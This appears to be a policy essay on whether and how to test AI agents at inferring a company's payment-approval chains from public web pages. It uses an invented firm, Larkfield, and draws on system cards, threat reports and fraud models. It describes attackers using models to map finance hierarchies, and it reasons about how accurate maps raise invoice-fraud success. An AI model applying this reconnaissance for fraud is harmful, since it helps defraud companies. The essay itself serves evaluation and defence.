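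Evaluators can reveal more than they intend in the information they supply. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the identifier of a published flaw may lead a model to exploit templates it already knows. They suggest that future tests supply only the flaw's location and general category. Job titles would cause the same problem at Larkfield, because an agent that sees "controller" on the chart can guess several approval rules from what controllers usually do. Replacing the titles with numbers would show how much the reporting lines themselves help, which at Larkfield should be very little.

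A score can also rise because of something other than the model. *Baselines Before Architecture* notes that researchers who build new security-testing systems often change the model, tools and budget along with the design, then credit the design with the improvement. It recommends running an ordinary coding agent on the same tasks as a control. A control is needed at least as much when testing how well agents research people, because Chen and colleagues' purpose-built agent greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy. An evaluator of Larkfield should report each model's results with both a plain agent and a specialized one, on the same budget.

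Each run also has to start from a clean environment. In tests reported in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model used progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved it time and money. Yu and colleagues avoided this by destroying and rebuilding each application before every run. An invented website is harder to damage than a vulnerable server, but if agents can save notes where later agents can read them, a later agent may find a finished list of approvers.

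### What developers' reports disclose

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a long document on its capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) sorts tracked capabilities into three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Neither fraud nor research on people is a category. If OpenAI has tested organizational mapping, the result would most naturally appear under cybersecurity. That section separates evaluations that inform the assessment of "Critical" capabilities, the top level, from "additional informational assessments". Judging by those headings, a model could score high on a test in the second group without the score affecting its rating.

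OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers some behaviour that would matter in a Larkfield test under other headings. It has a section on hallucinations and another on a broken search tool, which it places under deceptive interactions with users. An agent that names three approvers even though its searches failed would be a similar case. But a developer can measure honesty about failed searches without measuring whether successful searches lead to the right approver.

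According to the card, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can be more conservative, and cover more kinds of dual-use request, for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Dual-use requests are those with both harmless and harmful uses, such as asking who approves a company's invoices. The model might therefore answer that question freely for an evaluator with an ordinary account but refuse it for a flagged user. Because the refusal rate depends on the account as well as the model, an evaluation should say which kind of account it used.

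Published capability results may come from yet another configuration. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't describe the public products. Disabling safeguards is the right choice for measuring capability, but combining AISI's success rate with a refusal rate from the public product would not measure risk, since agents may refuse some parts of a long task and complete others.

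OpenAI also had the security company Irregular test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* names three sets of tests, which are FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and a collection of "atomic" challenges. On FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's three headline measures are vulnerabilities, exploitation and orchestration. A challenge can also involve plenty of reconnaissance, but this isn't scored separately. As with DeepMind's 11.11%, readers can't tell from the total how well the model researches people.

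Developers may have run such a test without reporting it in these documents. They have good reasons to withhold the details of dangerous-capability tests, and the best challenges stay private so that models can't train on them. A company might also have tested approval-chain mapping, found nothing alarming and left it out of an already long document. Rodriguez and colleagues published the techniques their challenges covered without publishing the challenges. Developers could easily remove the doubt in a similar way, by adding a line to the system card on whether any reconnaissance tests covered staff, reporting lines or approval authority.

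### Whether technical skill should come first

There is a reasonable case for leaving current test coverage as it is. To find historical attacks of exceptional impact, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for ones that caused or could have caused catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or espionage by states. Their thirteen cases include the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the NotPetya malware and the SolarWinds intrusion, but no payment fraud. Someone with a limited testing budget who worries mainly about disasters would spend it on testing the technical skills behind attacks like these.

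Technical skill could make it unnecessary to infer a company's hierarchy and approval chains from open sources such as job advertisements. An agent that takes over the company's network can look for the approval rules in the finance system or the controller's email. As models get better at breaking into networks, inference from open sources might become a method for attackers who lack the means to break in.

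That reply doesn't always hold, because some software doesn't contain the signing limits, as Dresdner Bank's didn't, and breaking in leaves traces that reading public web pages doesn't. Breaking in also still costs much more. Zorz gives the median cost of solving Zero Energy, whose network has no human defenders, as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Chen and colleagues' agent profiled a person for under $3. The two tasks are too different for a fair price comparison, but a fraudster who wants one invoice paid doesn't need to control the company's computers.

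Even if technical skill should take priority, a technical score is not a substitute for an organizational one. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its range results don't help predict whether it would map Larkfield perfectly or fail completely. Testing organizational skill directly would also cost evaluators little. Gruenbaum and colleagues paid 39 cents per attempt for questions about invented companies, so the price of one median GPT-6.2 Astra run would cover about 430 attempts. Web research would cost more per question, but even at ten times the price, the same money would be enough for a pilot.

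Future ranges may narrow the gap unintentionally. After Mythos Preview's results, AISI said it would work on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and RAND also recommends environments with active defenders. Both proposals are technical, but a defender who sees an unusual request has to decide whether the requester is authorized to make it. A range can simulate that decision only if its fictional company has staff, managers and approval rules.

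## What a score would and would not say about risk

An agent that did well on Larkfield would have shown that it can work out approval rules from web pages. To get from there to a higher risk of fraud takes five premises:

1. Attackers currently find it costly to work out who approves payments.
2. An agent makes this much cheaper.
3. The agent's map is accurate enough to act on.
4. Acting on the map makes frauds succeed more often, or lets fraudsters attempt more of them.
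5. The controls that companies already have don't cancel the gain.

A test gives direct evidence about the third premise, and about the second if the evaluator records costs and compares them with a baseline. The other three need evidence from elsewhere. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, and thinks they are independent, should put the chance that all five are true at $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$.

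### What research costs an attacker

The first two premises come from Rodriguez and colleagues' cost argument about cyberattacks in general. They compare their method to measuring inflation, where a statistics office prices a fixed basket of goods every year. An evaluator can price a fixed basket of typical attacks with and without AI. The savings at the stages that hold attackers back feed into a "cost differential score".

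The choice of basket drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks. The published examples include making sense of a public database of a target organization's personnel and writing more persuasive messages for business email compromise. These are separate entries, so they don't show that anyone used the first to help with the second. Much of the evidence also concerns known hacking groups of the kind that usually work for governments, and their targets and budgets differ from a fraudster's.

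Ten security experts at Google then estimated what it would cost to repeat thirteen severe historical attacks without AI. Reconnaissance took at least a tenth of the resources in seven of them. On average it accounted for 19.2% of the total, or $44,800. At the $500,000 salary used in the calculation, that is roughly a month of one expert's work. If reconnaissance is a share $s$ of an attack's cost and AI makes it $k$ times cheaper, the whole attack costs

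$$1 - s\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

of what it did before. With $s = 0.192$, even free reconnaissance would save less than a fifth. None of the thirteen attacks was an invoice fraud, where $s$ could be much larger because there is little else to pay for. But a fraudster can also skip the research altogether.

In August 2026, a campaign sent more than a million emails from fake executives asking for nearly $50,000. According to Microsoft (2026), the sender filled in each target's company name and an executive's name but kept the invoice numbers and the story largely the same. The emails even contradicted themselves about who was supposed to send the invoice to whom. Microsoft lists gathering information about executives, finance staff and suppliers among the campaign's techniques, but the emails themselves used little more than names.

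An earlier campaign needed even less information about its targets. Microsoft's (2026) review of email threats from April to June describes one sender who reached more than 67,000 users at over 42,000 organizations in under three hours on 1 June. The messages went to shared mailboxes for functions such as payroll, so the sender didn't have to find out who worked there. Some asked for valuable organizational information, in the form of a report on customers' unpaid invoices with the customers' contact details.

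Across the quarter, between 87% and 92% of first messages in business email compromise were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?". This is weaker evidence against the first premise than it seems, because a generic opener doesn't show how the sender chose the recipient or what the next message said. Counting emails also gives enormous weight to mass campaigns, since a crude fraud might involve a million messages while a carefully researched one involves five.

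Crude fraud could be common because research doesn't help, or because it helps but costs too much. Only in the second case would cheaper research matter. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $L$, and research costs an extra $\Delta c$ per company and raises the chance of success by $\Delta p$. The research pays if

$$\Delta p \cdot L > \Delta c.$$

Microsoft gives no figure for payments made in August, but suppose one email in 100,000 had led to a payment. A million emails would have brought in nearly $500,000. If researching a company took a day and cost $300, the research would have to raise the chance of success by 0.6 percentage points to cover its cost, to about 600 times what it was. If an agent did it for $3, a sevenfold improvement would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't tell from today's crude campaigns whether fraudsters would use a cheap map of a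 company's hierarchy. Even cheap research would have to improve the odds considerably to be more profitable than sending another batch of emails.

### Cheaper than what?

Chen and colleagues' agent profiled a researcher for under $3, which supports the second premise by analogy. But the relevant comparison is with what fraudsters can already get. Search engines are free, and data brokers sell names and job titles by the thousand. A fraudster with such a list has already solved much of the problem of scale.

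The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how to measure an agent's uplift over such tools. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers. In a controlled trial, researchers typically assign people at random to work with either the AI system or existing tools such as search engines. For approval chains, the group using existing tools should also have a paid directory. Larkfield would need an invented one, with the gaps and outdated entries that real directories have.

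An agent's advantage over a directory is probably that it can combine several pages to infer a rule no broker has recorded. It could also chart companies too small for brokers to cover in detail, although those companies tend to have fewer pages for it to read. No one has published a measurement of either advantage.

### What attackers already ask models for

Threat-intelligence reports provide the closest evidence from real attacks. The February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes how government-backed groups use language models to profile valuable targets, identify decision-makers in the defence sector and map organizational hierarchies. UNC2970, a North Korean group, used Google's Gemini to map technical job roles and salaries while researching cybersecurity and defence companies.

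By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had also seen attackers ask models for large companies' third-party relationships and for detailed hierarchies of particular departments, especially finance, internal security and human resources. These requests are very close to the task at Larkfield. The group says this information helps attackers write to people with administrative privileges or access to sensitive data, but it doesn't mention payment limits.

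According to Cybersecurity Dive, Google's researchers reported in September that a China-linked group had used models to profile high-value targets, and that an Iran-linked group had used them for reconnaissance and to target email addresses. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a growing shift from basic prompts to autonomous frameworks in which several agents work together. An evaluation of a single chat reply would therefore be an outdated model of what attackers do.

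Google did not say in its February and May accounts whether the hierarchies the models gave these attackers were accurate. Asking for a chart takes little effort, so the requests are weak evidence that the charts were accurate. Attackers evidently do act on some of this research. In one case from February, a group called UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. In another, Temp.HEX, a group based in China, compiled information on individuals in Pakistan and later went after similar targets there. But finding an email address is much easier than finding out who approves an invoice. Google also said in February that it had not seen government-backed groups gain any breakthrough capability from AI.

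How accurate a map must be depends on the fraud. A wrong name in a mass email hardly matters to the sender, but a wrong name in the middle of a long deception may alert the company. Overall accuracy can also understate the risk, because a fraudster can choose which maps to use. Suppose an agent studies 1,000 companies and gets the rule for large invoices right at 200 of them, an accuracy of 20%. If 80 of those 200 are among the 100 companies where the agent is most confident, a fraudster who targets only those 100 will have the right rule for 80% of them.

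### From a better map to more fraud

Nobody has shown that knowing an approval chain makes payment fraud succeed more often. Heiding and colleagues' small experiment found no benefit from individual profiles, but it measured clicks. A fraudulent payment may take several exchanges and more than one person's consent, and inside knowledge might matter more there. A trial could test this by having volunteers play the staff of an invented company and decide which payment requests to pay. Some requests would be based on a correct map of the approval chain and others on a wrong one.

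The number of attempts is more likely to be limited by the work that follows a reply, or by the supply of bank accounts to receive the money, than by a shortage of targets, since a sender can reach 42,000 organizations in an afternoon. A map of an organization's hierarchy doesn't reduce that work or provide more accounts. Agents might reduce the work, since Google's February report describes attackers using models to keep up believable conversations over many messages. If those conversations come to take little effort, a correct map would be more useful to attackers than it is now, because each reply could lead to a better-informed conversation.

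Then there are the controls. Suppose an invoice needs $n$ approvals, each approver lets a false invoice through with probability $q$, and somebody exposes the fraud with a call-back with probability $r$. If these are independent, the fraud succeeds with probability

$$q^n(1-r).$$

For a large invoice at Larkfield, $n = 3$. With $q = 0.5$ and no call-backs, the fraud succeeds 12.5% of the time. If a good map makes the story more plausible and raises $q$ to 0.7, it succeeds 34% of the time. If call-backs catch 90% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed, these figures fall to 1.3% and 3.4%. The call-back works just as well when the fraudster knows every approver. The map still makes fraud nearly three times as likely to succeed, but from a much lower starting point.

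The value of extra approvals depends more on the map, since they help only if each approver judges the request independently. Knowing the $10,000 threshold is of limited use to an attacker. With $q = 0.5$, a false invoice for $9,500, which needs only two approvals, succeeds twice as often as one for $50,000, but the expected amount stolen is less than half as large.

Technical filters are another layer of protection, and Microsoft recommends several, including checks on whether a message comes from the domain it claims. The messages of 1 June passed such checks because they came from a properly configured domain, although it had nothing to do with the executives they named. The fifth premise therefore depends on how consistently a company's staff make call-backs, which a test of an agent cannot measure.

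### Would this ability trigger a safety threshold?

Many AI developers publish frameworks that define how capable a model must be before they add safeguards or restrict its release. The Frontier Model Forum compared six members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The last column below is a judgment about an agent that could map approval chains very well but had no other dangerous ability.

| Developer | What the threshold requires, in brief | Met by mapping alone? |
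|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help for a moderately skilled person in finding and exploiting new, high-value vulnerabilities | No |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | No |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Very unlikely |
| Meta | Automated compromise of a well-protected company; automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws; or widespread economic damage through scaled fraud | No, but it could contribute to the third |
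| Microsoft | Medium: partly automating tasks such as generic target identification for a low-skilled attacker. High: meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Arguably medium, not high |
| OpenAI | High: removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Probably not |

Meta's third threshold is the only one that mentions fraud. It is defined by an outcome, so a developer would have to show that the model could cause widespread losses, and mapping an organization is only one step towards that. The word "scaled" fits mapping well, but Meta refers to "long form fraud and scams", which also suggests extended deception.

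Microsoft's medium tier comes closest to describing this ability, because it covers identifying targets and planning an attack without carrying it out. But it ties those tasks to exploiting vulnerabilities, so a strict reader could say it leaves out approval chains. OpenAI's threshold is also open to interpretation. An evaluator who believed research on organizations was a bottleneck could argue that an agent had removed it, but OpenAI's own examples are far more demanding.

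The Frontier Model Forum's report lists reconnaissance, including the collection of open-source intelligence about an organization, as a domain for testing. It also lists five indicators that a model may be near a threshold. One is help with attack planning, such as collecting information on particular targets. The others are discovering unknown software flaws, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system and attacking a hardened target autonomously. The Forum says developers should consider the five together and ask in each case whether the model does significantly better than existing resources. An excellent score at Larkfield would therefore be weak evidence of risk unless the model also did well on some of the other indicators.

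### Whether to test it anyway

The first argument against testing is that frameworks of this kind exist for extreme risks, and a false invoice is not one. The second is that the ability also has ordinary uses. UNC2970's research on job roles, in Google's words, "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance". If a high score led developers to make models refuse such requests, the refusals would inconvenience many salespeople and recruiters for each fraudster they stopped, and the fraudster could still buy a directory. A serious test would also require the evaluator to build an agent that would be useful to a fraudster.

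Small harms can add up, though. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to treat uplift that is spread over many novice attackers rather than concentrated in one large attack. In payment fraud, for example, if agents raised the losses from business email compromise reported to the FBI by 10% over their 2025 level, that would add about $300 million a year without any single incident severe enough for a safety framework to cover. Knowing who holds privileges is also useful in larger attacks, and a developer can't judge the combined effect of an agent's capabilities without measuring each one. Attackers are already asking models for the hierarchies of finance departments, but nobody has published how good the answers are.

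These arguments justify little more than a modest test. An evaluator could begin with invented companies, which are cheap to use and harm nobody, and check whether agents do better than simple guesses and an invented directory. There is little reason to continue if they don't. If agents do better, a trial with human participants would be worth its much higher cost, followed by the experiment on whether staff are more likely to pay requests based on a correct map. Meanwhile, developers could count the score as part of their evidence on cyber risk, without giving it a separate threshold.

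### Organizations that test themselves

A company that tests an agent on itself has the correct answers, which outside evaluators lack. Larkfield's controller could use an ordinary account with no access to internal files, ask an agent who approves the company's invoices, and mark the answer in a few minutes. If the agent had found the $10,000 threshold in an old guide for suppliers, the company could take the guide down.

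Removing pages may not hide the information, because copies may survive elsewhere. A company can hardly conceal who its CFO is, and public bodies may have a duty to publish their rules. It is more reliable to assume that outsiders know whatever the agent got right, and to check that the payment process would still stop a false request. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because an attacker may have a better agent or a leaked file. A company that relaxed its call-backs after a failed search would be worse off than if it had never run the audit.

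Models that refuse to map approval chains would also refuse to run these audits. Some developers are piloting programmes that give vetted defenders access to capabilities they withhold from others. The Frontier Model Forum points out that credentials can be faked, people change jobs, and small organizations may be unable to meet strict requirements. Self-audits need a narrower check than most defensive work, because the person asking only has to prove that they act for the organization the agent will study. Control of the company's web domain would be some evidence of that, though an employee planning a fraud might pass the same check. The provider could return only a score and a list of pages to fix, instead of the map itself.

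Audits could also improve the evidence about risk. If a few hundred companies reported how many of their rules an agent got right, without revealing the rules, researchers would have their first estimate of accuracy on real organizations. Companies that volunteer may have tighter controls than the rest, so researchers would need to compare results by company size and industry.

### How much to publish

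The overall scores carry little risk and are most useful to others, especially when published alongside baselines, costs and margins of error. Evaluators can also publish sample companies with full answers if they keep the companies used for scoring private. They should withhold the agent's instructions and code, and any map of a real organization.

Whether to publish results by type of source is harder to decide. If a test showed that one kind of document accounted for most of the correct approval rules, the result would help companies decide what to take down first, but it would also show fraudsters where to look. Fraudsters can act on it within hours, while a company may need months to review its old documents. An evaluator could first give the detailed result to industry bodies and affected organizations, through the kind of trusted network that the Frontier Model Forum recommends for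 sharing threat information, and publish a less detailed version later. This precaution is unnecessary for findings that are already widely known, such as that job advertisements name managers.
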